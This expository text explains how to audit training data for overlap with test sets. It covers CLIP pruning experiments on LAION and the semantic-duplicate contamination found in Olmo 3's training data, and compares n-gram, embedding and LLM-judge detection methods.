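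Agreement between encoders is weaker evidence than it seems. If each of two encoders misses a share m of the true matches, and their misses have a correlation of c, the share that both miss is

m² + c · m(1 − m).

With m = 20% and independent misses, a second encoder cuts the missed share from 20% to 4%. If the misses have a correlation of c = 0.7, the share falls only to about 15%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. Image encoders may behave differently, but an auditor cannot assume that networks from different developers make independent errors.

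How to combine encoders depends on the purpose. To remove matches from a training set, the auditor should delete every image that any encoder flags, although this also removes some harmless images. In the example with the dog sketch, that would remove four images and leave the street image. To choose pairs for a person to review, it makes sense to start with those that several encoders flag and then inspect a sample of the disagreements.

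An auditor can estimate a search's recall by planting altered versions of test images in a copy of the training set and running the whole procedure. If the procedure deletes 900 of 1,000 planted images, recall is 90%, give or take 2 percentage points. The alterations should include those the encoder is likely to handle badly, such as rotation for CLIP. The estimate covers only the kinds of change the auditor planted. A procedure with high recall for crops and rotations may still miss drawings of the same dog by another artist, so some of the planted images should be lookalikes chosen by people. The auditor must remove all planted images before training.

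Human labels on a random sample don't rely on any encoder's measure of similarity, but a random sample can easily miss rare images. If people check 300 random images from LAION-200M and find no sketch, the true share of sketches could still be as high as 1%, or 2 million images. After 19,000 images without a sketch, the upper limit would be about 0.016%, or some 32,000 images. Copies of one particular test image would almost never turn up in such a sample. To find individual matches, people should instead compare a sample of test images with the closest candidates from several encoders, including candidates below the deletion limit.

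Retraining shows how a deletion affects accuracy, which no similarity score can show. But it doesn't correct a faulty measure, because the retrained model still learns from the matches that the encoder missed. The most informative design trains a separate model on the data pruned by each encoder and compares the models' accuracy. If accuracy stays high with one encoder's pruning and collapses with the other's, the conclusion depends on the encoder. Each extra run in the 2023 study would have taken several days on eight data-centre GPUs, so a smaller training set may be necessary.

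### Why the domain classifier is less exposed

The domain classifiers that Mayilvahanan and colleagues built in 2024 also use a CLIP network and sorted training data for CLIP models. The risk of circularity is smaller here because a handbook and a human annotator define what a rendition is, rather than CLIP's embedding space. CLIP only supplies the features from which the classifier predicts the annotator's label.

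The labelled sample makes the classifier's errors countable, because each rendition it misses lowers its measured recall. A nearest-neighbour search gives no sign in its output that it has missed a lookalike. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could therefore measure that, at their strict settings, the classifiers found only about 40% of each class. When they rescored the classifiers with the labels from the three-person check, precision stayed at 95% for natural images and fell from 98% to 97% for renditions.

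Some dependence on CLIP remains. The rough classifier that suggested labels to the annotator was a fine-tuned CLIP network, so CLIP's mistakes could have influenced doubtful labels. A random sample is also too small to reveal rare kinds of rendition that CLIP misclassifies as photographs. But any that were left in LAION-Natural would help a model trained on it to recognize renditions, which would make a fall in accuracy smaller. Missed images therefore bias the 2024 study's result against that study's conclusion, whereas they bias the 2023 study's result towards its conclusion.

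## Remove the similar data, retrain and compare

Test images that resemble the training data may simply be easier, so comparing accuracy on similar and dissimilar test images doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. To avoid this problem, an auditor can delete the training images that resemble the test images, train a new model on the rest, and score it on the same test images. Any fall in accuracy must then come from the change in training.

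Removing the similar images changes more than similarity, though. The new dataset is smaller, and if the number of passes through the data stays fixed, the new model also trains for fewer steps. Deleting the same number of images at random from a second copy of the dataset controls for both. Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, and repeating the runs shows how much. The deleted images may also have been good training material for any purpose, with clear subjects and accurate captions. If so, accuracy should also fall on test sets unrelated to them.

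A small drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than a large one. Suppose the training set contains a near-copy of a dog sketch from the test set and 200 other drawings of dogs, and either would be enough for the model to recognize the sketch. The retrained model will still recognize it if we delete only the near-copy or only the other drawings, but not if we delete both. A retraining experiment therefore measures what the deleted images added to the remaining ones, and the result can depend on which images remain.

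### Near, far and random pruning

In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues began by removing 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M. They ranked the images by s_train, the similarity of each training image to its nearest test image. Near-pruning removes the most similar images first, far-pruning removes the least similar first, and random pruning ignores similarity. They then trained a new CLIP model on each remaining dataset.

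Near-pruning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val much faster than randomly pruning the same number of images, so similar images do matter. Far-pruning did little harm. CLIP trained without the 100 million images least similar to ImageNet-Sketch scored 50.2% on that test set, slightly more than the 48.6% it scored when trained on all of LAION-200M. Ranking images by their similarity to all six ImageNet test sets and keeping the top 100 million gave the same average accuracy as the full dataset, 50.7%. A subset of the same size, chosen by a deduplication method that did not use the test sets, gave 43.7%.

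Near-pruning might have removed LAION's best training images for any test, not just for ImageNet's. To check, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the same models on two digit datasets, MNIST (handwritten) and SVHN (house numbers). In several cases near-pruning raised accuracy on these datasets and far-pruning lowered it, so the images close to ImageNet's test sets are not better training data in general.

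These deletions are too broad to show much about the effect of close matches. Many of the 50 million images closest to a set of sketches resemble the sketches only loosely, and removing the training images nearest to one ImageNet test set also lowered accuracy on the other test sets. An experiment meant to support a claim about close matches needs a principled rule for when to stop deleting.

### Match ImageNet's similarity gap

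Mayilvahanan and colleagues stopped where LAION was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. For a training set D and a test set T, they define the similarity gap as the set of all nearest-neighbour similarities,

S(D, T) = { s_test(t; D) : t in T }.

The name is slightly confusing, because higher values in the set mean that the training data are closer. The definition keeps one value for each test image instead of an average, and those values serve as limits. The rule is to delete a LAION image x if, for at least one test image t,

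s(t, x) > s_test(t; ImageNet-Train).

Suppose there are two test sketches, whose nearest ImageNet images have similarities of 0.62 and 0.71.

| LAION image | Similarity to sketch 1 (limit 0.62) | Similarity to sketch 2 (limit 0.71) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | Delete, too close to sketch 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.73 | Delete, too close to sketch 2 |
| C, another sketch | 0.61 | 0.70 | Keep |
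| D | 0.64 | 0.30 | Delete, too close to sketch 1 |

The program keeps image C, which is fairly close to both test sketches, but removes image D, even though D's highest similarity (0.64) is lower than C's (0.70). No single cut-off on s_train would give both decisions, so the program has to compare each LAION image's similarity to each test image with that test image's own limit.

After the deletions, no LAION image is closer to a test image than the nearest ImageNet image, but LAION's nearest remaining image may be farther away. To make the two similarity gaps equal for every test image, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added ImageNet-Train to the training data, with captions of the form "a photo of a" plus the class name. The rule equalizes only the nearest neighbours, and LAION still had far more images just inside the limits than ImageNet did.

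### Eight million images, five points

They pruned the combined dataset separately for each test set and trained a model on each pruned dataset. The table shows each model's accuracy on the test set its training data was pruned for.

| Pruned for | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% |
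| ImageNet-Val | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed about 4% of the training images and lowered accuracy on that test set by 5.4 percentage points. Pruning for all six test sets at once removed 12.4 million images and lowered ImageNet-Sketch accuracy only slightly further, to 44.12%. Without ImageNet-Train in the training data, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 48.61% to 43.22%.

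These results lack a control run that removes the same number of images at random, though other runs partly fill this gap. The four models pruned for photographic test sets scored between 49.6% and 50.5% on ImageNet-Sketch, so chance seems to move the score by less than a point. Size can't explain much either, because cutting LAION-400M to LAION-200M lowered the score by only 0.8 points. The loss is also specific to sketch images, since the model pruned for sketches lost 0.3 points on ImageNet-Val and nothing on ObjectNet.

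Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.6 points, slightly more than the 3.4 points lost by pruning for ImageNet-R itself. This suggests that CLIP had learned about drawings in general from the deleted images, not just about the particular sketches they resembled. The evidence is not decisive, because the two test sets share many classes and pruning for ImageNet-Sketch removed more images.

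### What an ImageNet model would have scored

Whether 44.78% is a high score depends on what it is compared with. A model that recognizes photographs better will usually recognize sketches better too, without being any more robust to the change of style. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two invented models. The first scores 80% on a standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted data, but its score drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

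Their solution is to compare each model with what its standard accuracy would predict. They tested 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. Both accuracies are on a logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. If β is the prediction from this line, the effective robustness of a model f is

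ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f)).

An ordinary ImageNet model has an effective robustness of about zero, however accurate it is. The line fits some shifts very well, with an r² of 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

Effective robustness also explains why random removal is a useful control. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that, in earlier experiments, training on a random subset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the model moved down the line. If a deletion moves a model off its line, the cause is a change in the kind of training data, not just the amount.

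The CLIP model pruned for sketches scored 68.34% on ImageNet-Val. At that level, the line for ImageNet models predicts roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the pruned model's effective robustness is about 31 points, compared with about 36 before pruning. Removing the close matches while keeping the rest of the training data therefore cut CLIP's effective robustness by about 5 points, or 15%. The 14% is an approximate reading from a fitted line, but the pruned model's advantage does not depend on it. The ResNet-101 mentioned earlier scores higher on ImageNet-Val, at 77.2%, but only 27.6% on ImageNet-Sketch, 17 points below the pruned CLIP.

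CLIP differs from those ImageNet models in its training method as well as its data, since it learns from captions. To test whether the method matters, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained CLIP on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The CLIP models had roughly the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet models. Across all the experiments, only a different training distribution produced large gains, so the data probably accounts for most of the 31 points.

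A subtler problem is that ImageNet-Val is a fair standard test only for models trained on ImageNet. For a model trained on web images, it is already a shifted test set, so the model will score lower on it. The line will then predict a lower score on the sketches, which will make the model's effective robustness look larger. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, and reaches contradictory conclusions depending on which dataset supplies the standard test set. It proposes using one standard test set for each training distribution and predicting shifted accuracy from both scores. Adding ImageNet-Train to the pruned data reduced the problem, because it raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet-Val but by only 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch.

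Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse on both the standard and shifted test sets, if its standard accuracy falls enough. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the change in accuracy on the shifted test set as well, which they call relative robustness. For the sketch pruning, relative robustness is −5.4 points.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that close matches do not explain most of CLIP's performance on these test sets, and suggested that it learns more general features from large and diverse data. The pruning supports the first claim, but it does not show which of the remaining images were responsible for the performance, and millions of them were drawings. The researchers left open whether CLIP could learn to recognize a sketch of a dog from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

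### Remove every rendition

In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the style itself. They used the classifiers described earlier to select LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million images that are almost all photographs or photograph-like, and trained CLIP on it from scratch. The control was an equally large random subset of LAION-200M. Two further datasets, called LAION-Mix, replace 13 million and 16 million of the natural images, respectively, with renditions. The "cleaned" test sets contain only images that the classifiers confidently assign to the intended domain.

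| Training set, 57 million images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Natural, cleaned | Rendition, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random subset of LAION-200M | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| LAION-Mix, 13 million renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Mix, 16 million renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% | 38.58% | 42.07% |

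The rendition columns average seven test sets: ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and all of DomainNet's styles except photographs. Training without renditions nearly halved accuracy on these sets, from 40.66% to 21.98%. The drop was steeper on the cleaned versions, to 45% of the control's score, partly because the original test sets contain some photographs. Accuracy on the five natural test sets hardly changed, so LAION-Natural is not a poor training set in general.

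Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller datasets of 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images and divided the accuracy of each natural-only model by that of its control. On most of the cleaned rendition test sets, the ratio stayed around 0.4 at every size, so adding photographs did not close the gap. They expect the same for larger datasets, which is plausible but beyond the range they tested.

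Effective robustness shows the same pattern. On photographic test sets, models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as models trained on LAION-200M. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the LAION-Natural models fell most of the way to the ImageNet line. The few thousand renditions in ImageNet could have made that line too high. To check, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained some ResNet-50 networks on about a million ImageNet images classified as natural, and others on random ImageNet subsets of the same size. They found no significant difference between the two groups, so the renditions in ImageNet are too few to matter here.

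The experiments used about 28 CLIP models and 8,000 hours of data-centre GPU time. Because the ratio was so stable, an auditor with less compute could learn a lot from one pair of models trained on 4 million images each. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) instead starts from a finished CLIP model and uses unlearning (further training meant to remove part of what a model has learned) to approximate a model that never trained on the test domain. This avoids training from scratch, but an unlearned model may keep traces of the domain that a model trained from scratch would not have. Comparing the two kinds of model on a small dataset would show how good the approximation is.

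### Why the renditions had to go back in

The classifiers used to remove renditions from LAION-Natural also excluded ambiguous images, such as tattoos on visible skin, while the random subset kept its share of them. A model could plausibly learn something about drawings from such images, so comparing the two subsets can't show whether accuracy fell for lack of renditions or for lack of ambiguous images.

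LAION-Mix addresses this by replacing 13 million of LAION-Natural's images with clear renditions. It is the same size as LAION-Natural and also lacks the ambiguous images, yet average accuracy on the rendition tests rose from 21.98% to 40.48%, almost exactly the level of the random subset. Renditions are therefore enough to restore the lost accuracy.

Ambiguous images may still be useful. Testing this would require training on natural and ambiguous images without any renditions, and nobody has reported such a run. Existing results only hint at an answer, which depends on how many renditions the random subset contains. By the classifiers' default count, it has about 8 million, fewer than LAION-Mix. If so, it reached the same accuracy with fewer renditions, and the ambiguous images could have made up the difference. By the hand labels and the estimates corrected for missed images, it has 11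 to 15 million, about as many as LAION-Mix. In that case, the ambiguous images seem to have added little.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also did not control which objects appear in each dataset, so the added renditions may show the tested classes more often than the photographs they replaced. However, accuracy on photographs stayed the same after 13 million of them were removed, so the model already had enough examples of those classes in general.

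Training on photographs does improve accuracy on renditions to some extent. In a separate experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions step by step to natural datasets of different sizes. The models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings.

### How both results can be true

CLIP lost about a tenth of its accuracy on sketches after the 2023 pruning and about half of its accuracy on renditions after the 2024 removal. Most of the difference arises because the 2023 pruning left most renditions in the training data. By the strict count given earlier, pruning for all six test sets removed only about a quarter of LAION-200M's 15.8 million clearly identified renditions, leaving about 12.0 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later published exact counts that agree, with 3.75 million removed and 12.00 million left. The dataset behind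 the 44.78% result was pruned only for ImageNet-Sketch, which removed even fewer clearly identified renditions (2.48 million, or 16%) and left 13.27 million.

Even a quarter is probably too high an estimate of the share of renditions deleted. The strict classifiers miss most of LAION's renditions but find 71% of those in ImageNet-Sketch, and the deleted images are the ones that look most like the test images. If the classifiers also found 71% of the deleted renditions, about 5.3 million were deleted. That is 10% to 14% of the 38 to 52 million renditions that LAION-200M probably contains.

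The two experiments therefore test different counterfactuals. The 2023 study shows that CLIP would recognize sketches nearly as well as before if LAION held no closer match to them than ImageNet does but kept most of its other drawings. However, the CLIP encoder that chose the deletions may have missed some matches, which would inflate the result. The 2024 study shows that CLIP would recognize renditions about half as well if it had trained on almost nothing but photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the newer result directly challenges the older one. It does challenge the suggestion that CLIP had generalized beyond the styles in its training data, but it doesn't contradict the older measurement.

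Adding renditions also has diminishing returns. The first 13 million added to LAION-Natural raised accuracy on renditions by 18.5 points, and the next 3 million raised it by only 1.0. So removing almost a fifth of the renditions from a dataset with 16 million would lower accuracy by only about a point. The sketch pruning removed a similar share of the identified renditions but lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, which suggests that each close match contributes several times as much to accuracy as an average rendition. The comparison is rough, because the datasets and test sets differ and each figure comes from a single run. Deleting 2.5 million random renditions from LAION-200M and retraining would test this properly.

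### Between seen and unseen

Kempf and colleagues built training sets for two cases that neither of those studies covers. In one, the model has trained on several kinds of drawing but never on sketches. In the other, it has trained on sketches, but never on sketches of the object being tested. They started with captioned ImageNet photographs, added DomainNet photographs, and then added selected DomainNet styles while keeping the total size comparable. They tested every model on the same sketches of 15 classes, including axe, lion, penguin and saxophone, and the models had to choose among all 345 DomainNet classes. The last column shows how much of the distance between the lowest and highest scores each training set covers.

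| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 0% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% | 43% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9% | 70% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested classes included | 44.3% | 100% |

Where a spread over three runs was published, it is about 1 point, so the differences between scores are too large to be noise. Other styles and sketches of other objects also seem to help in different ways. Adding only the other styles to the photographs raised the score by 10.6 points, and adding only sketches of classes not on the answer list raised it by 7.6. Adding both raised it by 17.4, close to the sum of the two separate gains. Sketches of competing answers did not help.

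How much the other styles help depends on the style being tested. They closed 44% of the gap for clipart and none of it for paintings. For quickdraw, DomainNet's rough doodles, they raised accuracy only from 0.8% to 4.8%, while a model trained on doodles of the tested classes reached 51.5%. For sketches, most of the benefit came from clipart and paintings. A style missing from the training set can therefore still be close to one that is included, or it can differ so much that the other styles don't make up for its absence.

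A contaminated baseline can hide these effects. When Kempf and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photographs with CC12M, a web collection of about 10 million captioned images, the supposedly photograph-only model scored 48.3% on the sketches, and adding other styles raised that to only 51.2%. CC12M already contains many sketches and clipart images. The added styles were also a smaller share of the larger dataset, which would weaken their effect even without contamination. Someone who believed the "photographs only" label would conclude that CLIP hardly needs drawings to recognize sketches.

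Kempf and colleagues suggest that the pruned LAION of 2023 resembles the third row of the table, where the training set contains the style but no examples of the tested classes in that style. If so, recombining known objects with a known style would explain why accuracy stayed high. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because the 2023 rule deleted images by similarity, not by class. A sketch of a dog stayed in the training set if its similarity to every test image was below the limit, even slightly. The pruned dataset therefore probably belongs between the third and fourth rows.

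Dividing test data into "seen" and "unseen" hides most of these differences. None of the first three models in the table had trained on DomainNet sketches of the tested classes, so the test data counts as unseen for all three, yet their scores range from 19.5% to 36.9%. That 17-point range is more than twice the 7.4-point difference between the best of them and the model that had trained on such sketches. In this comparison, scores depended more on what related data the training set contained than on whether it included those sketches.

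The variety of the remaining data matters too. In tests with simple synthetic images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports better accuracy on unseen combinations when the training set covered more values of each concept, even if the number of combinations per value stayed the same. For image generators, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* reports that the number of distinct combinations in training matters more than the number of images. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* finds that how often individual objects appear in pretraining predicts CLIP's accuracy on images that combine them in ways absent from its training data. Two test sets can therefore both contain only unseen combinations and still differ greatly in how much the training data help.

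## Check text for problems that are the same in different words

An auditor of a language model must make the same choices as an auditor of CLIP: what to compare, which measure to use, and what threshold to set. The hard cases differ because a model may learn the solution to an exercise from a translation that shares no phrase with the original, whereas a cropped copy of a sketch still looks like the sketch.

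### One task in two wordings

MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, includes the task "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure", which means turning a list such as [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a function with the same purpose in the training data of the language model Olmo 3. Its notes describe the input as "A list that may contain other lists" and the output as "A flattened list of all elements".

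The most common check looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens (word pieces). Developers often use runs of 8 to 20, which rarely match by accident. Another check, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The sets A and B can hold n-grams instead of words. The table compares the test exercise with the real training text and an invented one.

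| Training text | Shared 5-word runs | Jaccard overlap | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A list that may contain other lists"; "A flattened list of all elements" | 0 | 2/18 = 0.11 | Yes |
| "Write a function to sort a given nested list structure" | 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 | No |

Both measures rank the wrong text higher. The real pair shares only the words "a" and "list", and a filter that looks for 13-word matches could never flag this exercise by its question, which has only ten words. Comparing the code would not help much either, because the benchmark's solution uses a loop and the training function calls itself.

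Embedding similarity works the same way for text as for images, and it can be high even when two texts share no words. The most expensive check is an LLM judge, a language model that takes both texts and a written definition and returns a label such as "same task" or "unrelated".

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its language models, compares the three approaches. The developers rewrote benchmark questions in 13 ways, including cropping, paraphrase and translation, and measured how many each method detected. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, n-gram overlap found 26.3% of the rewrites, embedding similarity 61.2% and the judge 87.5%. None of the three methods flagged any of 731 questions from a similar benchmark. The developers also found real cases in their candidate training data, such as competition problems translated into Chinese,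 some of which asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer.

### What makes two problems the same

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination. The relation is not symmetric. An exercise on sorting lists of any length is a duplicate of a test item on sorting five numbers, but an exercise that covers only part of a test problem is not a duplicate of that problem.

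In practice their judges applied a looser rule. The instructions for contest problems also let them accept a training problem that solves "a significant component" of the test problem, and a second check was whether it supplied an important algorithmic insight. In one accepted pair, the test exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training exercise is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but a model still has to come up with that step, so some people would call success on the test exercise generalization.

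Such pairs are common. Among the confirmed duplicates of contest problems, 63% used the same algorithm for a different problem statement, and only 10% were paraphrases in the same language.

### Search the training data of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 suits this kind of audit because the Allen Institute for AI published its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all of the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each test problem, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets. A Gemini model judged every pair, and a stronger one rechecked the flagged pairs.

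Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. None were found for MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries. The data for the last training stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

Standard filters removed few of the semantic duplicates. Searching for shared strings of 50 characters, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, removed the most of any single method, 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Matching 13-grams removed 6.1% and 0.1%. All the tested methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The filters may remove a larger share from raw data, because Olmo's developers had already removed some matches before publication.

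### Small error rates add up

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the judge. The judge recognized at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled identical or equivalent. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. They describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds because the judge missed duplicates more often than it accepted non-duplicates.

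That doesn't follow when duplicates are rare. A problem counts as duplicated if the judge accepts any of its candidates, so every candidate is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly accepts 4.5% of unrelated pairs, the rate measured for MBPP, then the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 unrelated candidates is

1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

False alarms at a rate of 5% cannot explain the MBPP result. About 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, and 40% of randomly chosen pairs from the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates.

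The CodeForces figure of 75.9% is less certain. With 468 problems and up to 500 candidates for each, the judge may have compared as many as 234,000 pairs, of which 1,150 ended up as confirmed duplicates. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about as many. The judge raised no false alarms on the hand-labelled CodeForces pairs that shared at most a technique, but 46 such pairs are too few to rule out a rate that low. The second check should have removed many false alarms, and the search also missed real duplicates because it covered only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true share could be higher or lower. False alarms are a less likely explanation for the 28.4% of problems whose closest match was a duplicate.

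### Train on half of a benchmark

Finding a duplicate does not show that it raises a score. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. They generated the duplicates with language models, for example by writing a new murder mystery from the same clues, and added worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original items of both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. As a further comparison, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts closest to the benchmark in embedding space.

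| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| | Closest non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates, paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
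| | Closest non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Closest non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by at least 20 points on both seen and unseen items, while the control's accuracy stayed about the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because accuracy improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

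The equal gains also show that having a duplicate of an item made no difference to the score on it. The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, only other mysteries from the same benchmark, so this is a case of domain contamination. Part of the gain came from the worked solutions, since accuracy reached only about 82% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them. Fine-tuning on new mysteries with unrelated plots would show whether duplicates add anything beyond practice on the genre.

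The other benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Paraphrases hardly helped on ZebraLogic, and combining three kinds of rewriting lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. About half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo's training data, so its "unseen" half was not truly unseen. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on the control, a programming benchmark called HumanEval, by 11.7 points. This was more than the gain on MBPP itself, so the improvement was not shallow.

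Unchanged scores on the control benchmarks are weak evidence in any case. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing gives about 24%. When a model scores that close to chance, its score may not rise even if its reasoning improves. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that have little to do with logic grids. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls from the same domain on which the model scores well above chance.

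### Add duplicates at a natural rate

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates exaggerates what happens in ordinary training. To estimate a realistic dose, Spiesberger and colleagues started from the finding that 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004,

or 4 duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, in which they replaced 500 with duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 items after ten passes through the data.

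| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. For Olmo 3, there was not yet any gain after five passes, and more than half of the final gap arose because the accuracy of the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

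The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose exercises resemble a lot of code on the web, but the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, the benchmark in the experiment, in the data they searched. The duplicates of all 125 items also made up 5% of the training examples, a large share for one narrow genre. The experiment shows that a modest number of duplicates can inflate a score, but not that published MuSR scores are inflated by 10 points.

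### Embeddings find candidates

In the Olmo data, the share of pairs that were duplicates rose from below 1% at cosine similarities under about 0.35 to between 60% and 85% at similarities above 0.8. Similarity is therefore a good way to decide which pairs to read, but 15% to 40% of the pairs above 0.8 were different problems.

Training on close texts that were not duplicates brought almost no benefit. The clearest case is ZebraLogic, where most of the closest matches were logic puzzles of the same type but much easier, and fine-tuning on them cut accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%. On MBPP, close non-duplicates raised accuracy by 2.4 points, and semantic duplicates raised it by 7.2 on the unseen half. That difference is no larger than its standard error, so it is only suggestive. The MuSR comparison is a poor test of closeness, because even the nearest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4.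 Establishing that training on an item helps therefore requires a training experiment, because closeness in an embedding space doesn't show it.

Deleting everything above a similarity threshold is also wasteful. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, audited 16 collections of mathematics problems used to train reasoning models. Two reviewers labelled pairs of training and test problems without seeing the similarity scores. In a sample of 80 training problems with at least one candidate match, a cosine threshold of 0.80 would have removed 59, 52 of them by mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.95 did not fix this, because precision was 82% on three collections held back for testing but 21% on the others.

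On the held-out collections, exact matching found 7% of the confirmed duplicates, and adding n-gram and Jaccard matching raised this to 30%. A policy that sent doubtful pairs to an LLM judge found 98%, with a precision of 98%. These percentages cover only pairs that the search picked out, so they don't account for duplicates it missed.

Xin's count of mistakes also depends on what counts as a duplicate. For example, a test question might ask how long a 120-mile trip takes at 40 miles an hour, while a training question asks about 200 miles at 50 miles an hour. Xin's reviewers would label the training question a changed instance and count removing it as a mistake. NVIDIA's judge labels such cases "method leakage" and removes the training question if it rates the unfair advantage as serious enough. Spiesberger and colleagues' functional definition makes the training question a duplicate, because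 anyone who learns to solve it can also solve the test question. Anyone who reports a number of duplicates should therefore also publish the judge's instructions.

A sensible procedure starts with the measures that take the least work. For example, *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for robots and other devices, searched the pretraining data for shared 5-grams, giving rare ones more weight. In the fine-tuning data, it also looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, passed these to an LLM judge, and had people inspect the results. Planting paraphrases and translations of test items would show how many duplicates never reach the judge.

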